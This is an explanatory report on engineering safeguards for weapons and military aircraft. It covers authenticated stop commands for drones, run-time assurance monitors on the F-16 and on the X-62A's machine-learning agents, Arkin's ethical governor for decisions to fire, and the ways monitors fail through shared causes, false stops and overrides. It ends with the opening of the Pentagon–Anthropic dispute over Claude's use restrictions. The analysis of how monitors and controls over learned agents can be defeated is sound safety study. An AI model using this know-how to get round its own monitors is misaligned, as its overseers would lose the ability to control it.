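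The United States has not announced a destruct system for its deployed missiles. The technology works on them, since the Air Force destroyed a faulty, unarmed Minuteman III over the Pacific during a test in November 2023. But the publicly known US safeguards still apply mainly before launch. According to the Arms Control Association, the Air Force requires safeguards in its nuclear software that make blocking a launch much easier than enabling one. The national security website War on the Rocks describes permissive action links on both silo-based and submarine-launched missiles, which suggests that the Navy has closed the gap Frankel identified.

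Better locks weaken the case for a destruct system, because they make an unauthorised launch less likely. They would not help if a president ordered a launch because of a false alarm and learned the truth ten minutes later.

### Stop commands for conventional weapons

A forged stop command is much less dangerous to a fleet of drones than to a nuclear deterrent. An army that loses 50 drones can usually send more, and it may already control them by radio. The risk of forgery is therefore rarely a good reason to leave out the stop command, though it does justify protecting it. Drones also face some attacks that a missile in a silo does not.

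To prevent forgery, the control station and the drone can share a secret key. The station uses the key to calculate a short number, called an authentication tag, from each command and sends it with the command. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the tags differ. With a 128-bit tag, an enemy making a million guesses a second would have practically no chance of success. Frankel's limit on attempts would be a mistake here, because an enemy could use up the attempts with false codes and lock out the real operator.

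A tag doesn't prevent an enemy from recording a genuine stop command and playing it back later. Frankel's missiles did not have this problem, because each code would destroy the only missile that accepted it, but a drone may stop and fly again the next day. Engineers can number the commands so that the drone rejects any it has already received. But an enemy might record a command while jamming the drone's receiver, and the drone would then accept it later as new. The command also needs an expiry time, and the drone needs a reliable clock.

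The same protection matters for a heartbeat signal, which keeps a drone running for as long as the drone receives it. An enemy who could replay an old signal could keep an errant drone flying after its operator switched off the transmitter.

Drones also crash in enemy territory, where engineers can take them apart. If every drone has the same secret key, a key recovered from one wreck may work on the whole fleet. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage, but then the operator can't stop a swarm with one message.

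Digital signatures solve much of this problem. The control station signs each command with a private key that it never shares, and the drones carry only a public key, which can check a signature but not create one. A captured drone therefore doesn't help an enemy forge commands for the others. But a common type of signature is 512 bits long, compared with 32 for Frankel's code, and would take 3.2 seconds to send instead of 0.2 at the slow rate he assumed. Most modern links are far faster, but jamming can force them to slow down.

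A signature can't protect against an enemy who captures the control station or recruits someone who works there. It also can't show that a genuine command is wise, since an operator who mistakes a working drone for a malfunctioning one will send a stop command with a valid signature.

Authentication also doesn't help a command get through jamming. In Frankel's case, the country under threat would want the destruct signal to arrive, because the missile was heading towards it. On a battlefield, an enemy may welcome a drone turning on its owner's troops, and would have good reason to block the stop command.

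Repeating the command helps only if the interference comes and goes. Frankel planned to send each code six times. If each attempt had an independent 0.4 chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.6^6, or about 0.95. But a jammer that stayed on throughout could block all six. The drone would then need a default that works without a command, such as a timer.

On a test range, RCC 319 requires remotely piloted aircraft to have more than one way to end a flight. If an aircraft has an independent termination system, that system takes priority over the normal control link. These rules apply only while the range is responsible for safety, so an armed force could test a drone with a kill switch and then deploy it in combat without one. To keep the switch, the force has to include it in the requirements for the combat version and test it against enemy attempts to block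 or forge the command.

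## Safety software that takes control of an aircraft

Supervisory software on a fighter with a pilot aboard has to stop a dangerous action and keep the aircraft flying, unlike a rocket's destruct system, which protects people by ending the flight. The US Air Force began installing such software on its F-16s in 2014, and engineers have since used the same method to let machine-learning programs fly a fighter in mock dogfights.

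Run-time assurance splits the control of a vehicle into four parts. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes them. The primary controller normally controls the vehicle. It may be a neural network or a human pilot, and engineers don't have to prove that it is safe. The monitor checks the vehicle's position and speed and the primary controller's next command. The backup controller can carry out one or a few simple manoeuvres, such as a climb. The switch connects either the primary controller or the backup to the engine and control surfaces.

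These parts repeat the same steps many times a second. The primary controller proposes a command, and the monitor calculates where that command would take the vehicle. It then checks whether the backup could still avoid harm from there. If so, the switch lets the command through unchanged. If not, the backup takes over:

command = primary's command, if the backup could still avoid harm afterwards; otherwise, backup's command

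The monitor does not need to model how the primary controller works, so engineers can retrain a neural-network controller without rechecking the monitor, backup and switch. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the primary controller, not replace it. With a bad controller, the monitor would constantly switch to the backup and expose any weakness in it.

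Most of the steps in stopping the system now run on one computer, so they don't require a radio link or an attentive operator. But the sensors must still be accurate, and the backup must still work.

Engineers must also decide when the primary controller gets control back. If the switch returns it the instant the danger passes, a bad primary controller may head back towards the limit, and control may alternate between it and the backup. A "latched" system avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a clear path ahead or a human's approval. The Reaper that crashed at Kanoya shows why the return of control matters, since it stalled just after control returned to a pilot whose throttle was at idle.

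### Why the monitor must act early

A monitor that waits until an aircraft breaks a limit acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. They therefore distinguish states that break no rule from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the vehicle can still avoid breaking one. For a system with a backup, the safe set contains every state from which the backup can avoid harm.

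Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres a second, and its backup can pull up with a net vertical deceleration of 20 metres a second squared. If v is the speed of descent and a is the deceleration, the aircraft loses this much height before it levels out:

height lost = v² / (2a) = 100² / (2 × 20) = 250 m

The pull-up takes five seconds. Over flat ground, the safe set is every combination of height and speed for which the height is at least v²/(2a). At 200 metres, the aircraft in the example is undamaged but has left the safe set, because even if the backup took over at once, the aircraft would hit the ground at about 45 metres a second.

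The backup also needs time to take effect, because the computer must run its calculation and the aircraft may have to roll upright before it can climb. With a delay of d seconds and a buffer of b metres for errors in the measurements, the monitor must act at or above this height:

switch height = (v × d) + v² / (2a) + b

With a one-second delay and a 50-metre buffer, the switch height is 100 + 250 + 50, or 400 metres. If the aircraft were descending twice as fast, the switch height would be 1,250 metres, because the height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of the speed.

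The result depends on an accurate model of the aircraft. If damage or a heavy load cut the deceleration to 15 metres per second squared, the pull-up would take about 333 metres instead of 250. The 50-metre buffer would not cover the extra 83 metres, and the aircraft would crash even though the monitor had acted when its designers intended.

A formula is enough for one dimension, but a real fighter also banks, turns and changes speed over uneven ground, so working out the whole safe set in advance may be impractical. Engineers can instead have the computer repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre during the flight, starting from the aircraft's current state, to check whether it would still succeed. The simulated path should end in something the aircraft can keep doing safely, such as circling, since it can't stop as a car can. Simulating further ahead allows the manoeuvre more time to reach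 such an ending, but makes the prediction less accurate.

### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the best-known version of this design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. They wanted engineers to be able to upgrade a working system's control software without putting the system at risk. If the new software misbehaved, a simpler and well-tested controller would take over.

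The standards body ASTM International applied the idea to uncrewed aircraft in F3269, first published in 2017. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as the first ASTM standard for run-time assurance on such aircraft. It gives developers a possible route to certification for software they cannot fully check, because much of what they must prove is instead about the monitor, the switch and, in some designs, the backup.

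F3269 also covers aircraft with several backups, for instance one that avoids the ground, one that avoids other aircraft and one that stays out of forbidden airspace. An aircraft may need two of these at once. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, so it might cross a geofence to avoid a hillside. That is usually the right choice, though perhaps not when the geofence follows a hostile border.

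A single system that considers all the dangers together can look for a manoeuvre that avoids them, but Hobbs and colleagues say it takes much more time and money to develop. The Air Force Research Laboratory has helped to build one. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes how it combines protection against hitting the ground with protection against hitting other aircraft.

A later edition of F3269 left room for designs without a simple switch. A safety filter makes the smallest change to a command that will keep the vehicle in the safe set. If u is the command that the filter sends and u₀ is the one that the primary controller wanted, the filter solves:

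minimise (u − u₀)², subject to the vehicle staying in the safe set

If a pilot dives too steeply, a switch would do nothing until the last moment and then pull the aircraft up hard. A filter would gradually limit how steeply the aircraft could dive. The filter is smoother and interferes less with the flight, but it needs more computing power and harder mathematics.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

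Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness or become disoriented. Weber reports that such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths and 26 per cent of aircraft losses. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a form of run-time assurance in which the human pilot is the primary controller.

Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the escape path that the F-16 would follow if the software took over. It uses the aircraft's position and a digital terrain map to compare that path, plus a buffer, with the ground below. When the escape path is about to touch the terrain, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. At a shallow angle, 5g gives a net upward acceleration of about 39 metres per second squared, so an F-16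 descending at 100 metres per second would lose about 130 metres of altitude after reaching 5g.

The system's designers chose a single escape manoeuvre, rather than calculating a different one for every situation, because they could check it in advance and because pilots already trained to fly it.

The designers required Auto GCAS first to do no harm, second not to interfere, and only third to prevent collisions. It must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is flying too slowly to pull up, or if equipment it depends on has failed. A bad position reading could otherwise make it roll a working aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

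To define when an automatic recovery interferes with the pilot, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the researchers decided that a recovery does not count as interference if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still work, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

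In the earlier example, with a one-second delay, the lowest height at which the monitor can act in time is 350 metres. The aircraft takes 1.5 seconds to descend to that height from 500 metres, so the monitor has a band of 150 metres in which to act, and any buffer for errors has to fit inside it. A larger buffer would protect against worse errors but would cause recoveries that pilots found unnecessary.

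Those false stops could also prevent necessary ones if pilots respond by switching the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots do so. For low-level flying, they can instead select a mode with smaller buffers, which reduces their protection without removing it.

The Air Force, the Defense Department and NASA began developing the F-16 version in 2007, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Before production testing, researchers flew it for 141 hours and it made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, some among the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada, the magazine reported. The software therefore took over about 11 times an hour, far more often than a drone's lost-link software does on ordinary flights.

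In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, saw what was happening and ordered him three times over the radio to recover, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

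According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business has said it saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Lockheed Martin sells the system, but its minimum is only one pilot and one aircraft higher than the laboratory's count.

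These figures leave out crashes that the software update failed to prevent and unnecessary recoveries, so they don't show how often it works. The laboratory says it can prevent 98 per cent of crashes into terrain, which would prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths.

Auto GCAS has been hard to add to some older aircraft because it has to be able to move the control surfaces. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, which the system's digital software could not operate without a new interface. Taiwan was still waiting for Auto GCAS when an F-16 crashed into the sea on 6 January 2026, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026). A former F-16 instructor told the outlet that people should not be too quick to blame the lack of the system. Auto GCAS takes data from the aircraft's mission computer, so if that computer had failed, Auto GCAS could not have acted either,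 which would be a common-cause failure.

The US military added the system to the F-35 in 2019, and the Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Machine-learning pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that its computers can make it fly like other aircraft. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, used the X-62A to test whether machine-learning programs, or "agents", could fly in a dogfight. The aircraft made 21 test flights for the project between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In 2023, an agent flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

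The first flights did not entirely match the simulations in which the agents had trained. DARPA (2023) quoted a member of the test team who reported no major issues but "some differences", which he said were to be expected. Small differences like these are a good reason to put the protection outside the agent, because an agent that has learned to stay within a limit in a simulator may not do so in flight.

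The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, according to an official Air Force account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Checking so much new code to the usual standard between flights would have been very slow. Because the aircraft had separate protections, engineers could update an agent and fly it again within hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

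According to *Autonomy for the World*, an account by Shield AI, one of the contractors, the pilots and engineers set limits for the dogfights, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. An agent that broke a limit would end the engagement. An aircraft that dived below 10,000 feet would still have plenty of height to recover over most terrain.

The X-62A also had automatic "safety trips", which disconnect experimental software from the controls when the aircraft exceeds set limits. Engineers had built them for earlier experiments and left them unchanged for the AI flights. Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that his team was giving the aircraft to "completely unproven robots". He said the team could still rate every test as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying, because of the trips.

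Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI independently. Kohler reports that they never had to use their safety switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but not all 21 flights were necessarily dogfights, and Kohler's statement does not show how often the automatic trips acted. The flights were also too few to show how often a rare failure would occur.

The safety pilots would have had little time to react in the closest encounters. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their combined speed and they had been heading straight at each other, they would have collided in about 1.1 seconds. A surprised pilot could easily take longer to react, so the protection has to come from keeping the aircraft on paths that do not meet.

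*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzed the hazards of a similar experiment, in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft in formation with another. Run-time assurance software would prevent a collision, and extra space between the aircraft would let a safety pilot on either one recover if the test broke its safety boundaries. The software and the pilot each need their own margin, because a pilot who can take over only after the software has used up all the space has no room left to recover.

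The Air Force hopes to use what it learns on the X-62A in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. It expected to field more than a thousand of them within a decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. These jets will have no safety pilot on board, and a remote operator could do that job only through a data link, which an enemy could jam.

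### Later tests

The AI combat flights continued in 2024, when Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A's front seat. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*.

That September, engineers used the aircraft to test a safety filter. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter met all 14 of its test points, including ones in which pilots deliberately pushed against the limits. A human was flying, so the tests did not show how the filter would cope with an agent, though a test pilot trying to break a limit may be a harsher test than an agent trying to win a dogfight. In one earlier simulation, described in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a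 neural network flew a model of the X-62A towards another aircraft and a similar filter had to steer it away.

Engineers have also tried to monitor the agents. In a project called Have Remy, agents flew the X-62A near the aircraft's limits in missile-evasion tests. New algorithms measured how closely the agents' flying matched their performance in simulation, according to The Aviationist (2026). A growing mismatch could warn a pilot before the aircraft reached any physical limit. This comparison would not expose an agent that had learned the wrong behaviour in the simulator and repeated it perfectly in the air.

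Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that in April 2026 AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights. Earlier tests had typically relied on simulated sensor data, which is much cleaner. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* reports that a safety pilot was on board, as on all the test flights.

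A parallel programme that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested improved safety rules for keeping an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. It also put an outside supplier's agent on the X-62A, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The combination is useful because an air force that buys agents from several companies will want one set of limits for all of them. In its announcement, the Air Force did not say how often the rules had to intervene or whether they always succeeded.

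### Why these are favourable cases

The ground is an unusually easy danger to monitor because it does not move and engineers can map it before the flight. The computer can calculate how close the aircraft is to the ground, in metres and seconds, without working out anyone's intentions. Auto GCAS also has a manoeuvre that nearly always removes the danger, and an unnecessary climb usually does little more than annoy the pilot.

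Avoiding another aircraft is harder because it can turn. The Air Force's system for avoiding mid-air collisions chooses among nine manoeuvres instead of relying on one. The formation-flying analysis required protection only against "reasonable" speeds and turns by the lead aircraft. That is fair for a planned test with a cooperative pilot, but an enemy pilot has good reason to exceed those limits.

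Combat can make the backup manoeuvre dangerous. A pilot flying low to hide from enemy radar may be safer staying near the ground than climbing into view, and a program that measures only the distance to the terrain cannot compare those two risks. A monitor for decisions to fire would be even harder to build, because no instrument can measure whether a target is lawful.

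## Software that would veto a weapon's decision to fire

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known software for judging whether a weapon may fire. He worked on it between 2007 and 2009 with funding from the US Army Research Office, and called it an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines from running too fast.

### How the ethical governor works

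The governor sits between the software that chooses a weapon's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Any attack the software proposes has to pass through the governor first, much as in run-time assurance on a fighter jet.

Arkin and his students wrote each rule as a short data record with a description for people and a logical formula for the computer. Prohibitions cover what the weapon must not attack, and obligations cover what its orders require it to attack. The formula that protects cultural sites, for example, is true when the weapon has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Rules from the laws of war stay in memory for every mission, and changing them requires "two-key" permission. The rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force, change from mission to mission.

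To apply these rules, the governor needs facts about the target. The weapon's perception software gives each possible target a class, such as combatant, and a figure for how certain the classification is. Planners set the minimum certainty before the mission. The governor combines this information with maps and orders to produce statements such as "target is within the kill zone", and repeats the process each time the controller proposes an action. It lets the weapon fire only if all four of these conditions hold:

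- certainty ≥ threshold
- no prohibition applies
- at least one obligation applies
- expected harm ≤ limit for this target

The governor lets the weapon fire only if an order requires the attack and no prohibition forbids it. Otherwise the weapon holds fire, and the governor reports which rule blocked the attack. Requiring an order is a good default, because the people who write the prohibitions are bound to forget some cases.

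The harm limit depends on the target's military necessity, which is rated from 1 to 5. At 1, the governor blocks any attack that would cause collateral damage. It allows low damage at 2, medium damage at 3 and 4, and high damage at 5. The governor starts with the most effective weapon on board and searches for release points from which that weapon would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition. It estimates the deaths and damage to buildings for each point and keeps the least harmful one. If that point exceeds the limit, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

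Arkin's team made up the numbers for the prototype, but the design gives great power to whoever sets them. An officer who rated a target 5 instead of 2 would remove most of the protection for people nearby, although the ban on hitting a hospital would still apply.

### What the simulations showed

The team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. They set the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could stop an attack.

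In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The controller proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor found a release point for a GBU-12 that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the target's rating of 2 permitted low collateral damage, but would have blocked it at a rating of 1.

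The governor accepted the first weapon that met the limit, so it did not check whether a smaller one would do less harm. In the team's figures, a Hellfire missile endangered non-combatants within 20 feet and a GBU-12 bomb within 2,000 feet. But a Hellfire had a 20 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 90 per cent for the bomb. If each missile's chance was independent, all four together would have had about a 59 per cent chance. A commander might still have chosen the bomb, but would probably have wanted to see the comparison.

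The simulations showed that the governor could apply its rules correctly when it had the right facts. Both scenarios began with the drone correctly identifying the enemy, and the governor already had the locations of the cemetery and the hospital. Arkin and his colleagues called accurate identification amid the confusion of war a "major assumption" of their research. The simulations therefore do not show how often the governor would block a mistaken attack in the field.

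### Overruling the governor

The operator can overrule the governor, either to stop an attack or to force one. Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that one control is like a big red button marked "don't shoot". The other makes the weapon carry out an attack that the governor has blocked. The software first displays its reason for blocking the attack, and two people must then approve the use of force. It also sends a message to military lawyers, who review the decision afterwards.

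Requiring one person to stop an attack but two to force one is sensible, because a wrongful attack is usually harder to undo than a wrongly stopped one. But jamming could block both controls. Even with a working link, two determined people could order an attack on the cemetery, and the lawyers would learn of it too late to save anyone there.

The Army gave Arkin $300,000 over three years, far less than his earlier Defense Department grants. He said he had received little or no feedback and did not know whether the department meant to use his design.

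### Two later proposals

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, warned that the governor could become a "functionality choke" that blocked legitimate attacks because it had too few rules for real situations. In his alternative, the weapon turns its sensor data into a "codified key", a record of the time, the target's identity, whether the target is hostile and whether it is a combatant. Each key is meant to trigger one of 14 switching rules. If a target surrenders, the weapon keeps tracking it but does not attack. If a fault corrupts the key, the weapon does not start the attack. If a key triggers several rules, the weapon waits for another key.

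Musandu's weapon keeps producing keys after launch, which is the most useful difference from Arkin's design. In his example, a missile is flying towards what appears to be a man planting a roadside bomb when its software identifies a toddler playing marbles, and it aborts. Arkin's governor checks an attack before release, when the sensors may be too far away to detect this. But another of Musandu's rules lets a weapon start an attack after identifying a target as hostile from its behaviour, so the same key can trigger an attack as well as prevent one. His paper contains no computer code or tests.

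*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) proposes that specialist operators monitor the inner workings of a weapon's neural networks while others do the fighting, much as mahouts controlled war elephants while soldiers fought from the animals' backs. If a network behaved oddly, an operator could switch it off, replace it with a different one or fall back on fixed rules. If jamming cut off the operators, an AI "proxy" trained to imitate them would take over. As a further backup, a simple failsafe could withdraw the weapon if it behaved erratically or went too long without human supervision.

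Swapping models is useful when switching the AI off would leave troops undefended. The failsafe's time limit is also sound, because it does not depend on recognising anything. The proxy is the weak part, since it is another learned program and, as Feldman and his colleagues accept, such programs can drift from their task. Monitoring a network's internal activity may reveal that it has trouble classifying an image, but that activity may look normal when the network classifies a farmer's rake as a rifle with high confidence.

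The proposal also allows for models with "unrestricted targeting" in very special conditions, under direct human control. An operator could therefore swap models to loosen a weapon's limits as well as tighten them. Feldman and his colleagues describe a concept and report no trials. The X-62A flights in April 2026 tested supervisory rules in the air, but not rules for judging targets.

### Whether the monitor can see what the weapon misses

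A monitor that judges targets has to recognise the same things as the weapon it checks. If an enemy is wounded or has surrendered, the governor's procedure is to tell friendly forces to take him prisoner, but it can do this only if some program has recognised his injury or surrender. If the perception software mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, the governor will receive the label "army truck", find no prohibition and let the weapon fire. Engineers could give the monitor better recognition software than the weapon has, but they would then have good reason to put it in the weapon too.

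Some rules depend much less on recognising what the target is. A monitor can check whether a target is inside the kill zone, whether it is near a hospital on the map and whether a ceasefire has begun. These checks work even when the perception software misidentifies the target, as long as the map, clock and navigation are right. In the cemetery scenario, the governor needed the cemetery's location but did not have to recognise a funeral.

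In harder cases, Arkin says, a robot can hold fire when it is unsure. He argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it does not need to shoot first and ask questions later. In IEEE Spectrum he called this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy.

Arkin also compares robots with human soldiers, not with a perfect standard. He cites a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating non-combatants. The survey supports his point that anger leads to abuse, which a machine without anger might avoid. It is much weaker evidence about mistaken identity, because the mistreatment it covered was needlessly damaging property and hitting or kicking people.

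Holding fire when the software's certainty is low is a good rule if the certainty figure is accurate. With an accurate figure and a threshold of 0.95, no more than about one attack in 20 would be on a misclassified target. But the figure comes from the same software that may be misclassifying the target, and an enemy may be trying to deceive it. Arkin himself listed telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that remained.

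Holding fire can also get people killed. Arkin wrote in Communications of the ACM that autonomous weapons could take far more risk on behalf of non-combatants than soldiers can. That is true of a robot by itself, since an army can replace it, but a platoon under attack may be relying on the robot's gun, and the soldiers would share the risk. An enemy who learned the rules could also stop the weapon from firing by parking his launchers beside a mosque or pretending to surrender.

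### When both layers make the same mistake

Common-cause failures can remove much of the protection that a second layer adds. Suppose a weapon's own checks and a separate monitor each miss 10 per cent of errors. Both will miss only 1 per cent of errors (0.1 × 0.1) if their failures are independent, but more if the same flaw tends to make both fail.

Now suppose a fifth of each layer's failures have a shared cause, such as smoke in front of a camera that both use. Shared failures then let 2 per cent of errors past both layers. Each layer also misses another 8 per cent for reasons of its own, and these failures sometimes coincide by chance:

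errors that pass both layers = 0.02 + (0.08 × 0.08) ≈ 0.026

The two layers together miss about 2.6 per cent of errors, more than two and a half times the figure from the simple calculation. A third layer with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 2.1 per cent, while three independent layers would miss 0.1 per cent. Giving the monitor its own camera would help more than adding another program behind the existing one.

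Separate cameras would not make the programs independent, though, because people who write software separately often make the same mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities each to write a program for a simple missile defence from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

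In "N-version programming", several programmers each write a version of the same program, and the computer follows the majority. This protects best if the versions fail independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested. After each version had passed 200 tests, they ran all of them on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

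Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99 per cent of the million cases. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 cases. They did so in 1,255, and in two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is not always true when a computer rounds its numbers. Students at both universities made mistakes that made their programs fail in the same cases, so a shared teacher or classroom could not explain the result.

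Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment. They said it was a small class project without a rigorous development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

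In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They added that their critics were counting identical faults, although two different faults can make programs fail in the same case. Their strongest answer cited a NASA-led study that one of the critics, John Kelly, had worked on. That study tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent.

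The criticism about size is still partly fair, since the programs averaged only about 550 lines. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested and did not claim that extra versions were useless. In their reply, they reported that a single program failed, on average, about 700 times in a million, while three programs voting together failed about 40 times. That is a large improvement, but if failures had been independent, the group would have failed only about once.

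In a follow-up study of the 27 programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers worked would not greatly reduce the shared failures. The issue has returned now that AI can write many versions of a program cheaply. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun to experiment with this. Using the same language model to write every version is an obvious source of shared mistakes. A targeting network and a monitor would have a similar problem if engineers trained both on the same photographs.

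Adding the monitor late in development can make the problem worse. In 2019 Bruce Jette, then the US Army's acquisitions chief, described a tank turret that would find and shoot targets by itself. He planned to build the whole system first and then add an interface for "any safety concerns" (Field 2019, *Top US Army official*). Jette argued that this was easier than assembling the turret from separate pieces. He may have been right about the engineering, and the ethical governor is also largely a bolt-on component. But a monitor added at the end will probably have to use the turret's existing sensors, so it will miss anything they fail to detect.

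### The cost of false stops

The share of stops that are false grows as errors become rarer. Suppose only 10 of 10,000 engagements are errant. The monitor catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly stops 2 per cent of the other 9,990:

correct stops = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false stops = 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200

About 21 of every 22 stops are therefore mistakes. To reduce false stops to half of the total, engineers would have to cut the false-stop rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent without making the monitor miss more errant attacks.

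Two hundred false stops may be acceptable if they prevent nine or ten wrongful attacks on buildings, but false stops are more dangerous in missile defence. If a ship faces 200 incoming missiles over a war, a 2 per cent false-stop rate means its defences will wrongly hold fire against about four of them.

After 20 mistaken blocks in a row, the two people who can overrule Arkin's governor would probably expect the next block to be mistaken too, which is the reverse of the Patriot crews' automation bias. If the two people overruled 95 per cent of all blocks without looking closely, the monitor would on average prevent fewer than one of the 10 errant attacks.

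### Who monitors the monitor

A monitor can also fail, as can a second monitor watching it, so at some point engineers have to rely on a part simple enough to check thoroughly. One option is an electrical switch that works like a drone's heartbeat timer, blocking firing unless the monitor keeps sending permission. Arkin's prototype used both a message to permit an attack and a message to suppress it. If a weapon relied only on the suppression message, a crashed monitor could not stop any attack.

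Two monitors can also check each other if there is a safe response when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if their results differed. A drone hunting for vehicles could similarly hold fire, but a missile-defence battery has no such safe response. A second monitor with its own veto would also nearly double the false stops. If each independently blocked 2 per cent of sound attacks, together they would block almost 4 per cent.

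Monitors can't protect against bad orders, however they are arranged, because the software applies whatever kill zone and necessity rating people have entered. Arkin required two keys to change the laws of war stored in the governor's memory. A two-key requirement for necessity ratings would be easy to add, and it would prevent one officer from raising a target's rating from 2 to 5 alone.

Outsiders would also find it hard to check the monitor. Musandu argued that the only way to know whether an autonomous weapon complies with the laws of war is to capture it, take it apart and test it. He overstates the difficulty for the army that owns the weapon, which already has it and can test it. Once the weapon was in use, that army would also need to record every block and override and have people outside the unit investigate them. Otherwise it could not tell the nine or ten correct stops from the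 200 false ones.

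## AI models on military networks: who can switch them off

Arkin's governor would have belonged to the army that used the weapon. In 2026 the Pentagon accused Anthropic, a private AI company, of seeking a veto over military operations through its large language model, Claude, which was already running on classified networks. The accusation led to two lawsuits with opposite results.

### The "operational veto"

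American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon has had its own version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses", and Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum extended that condition to all Pentagon AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

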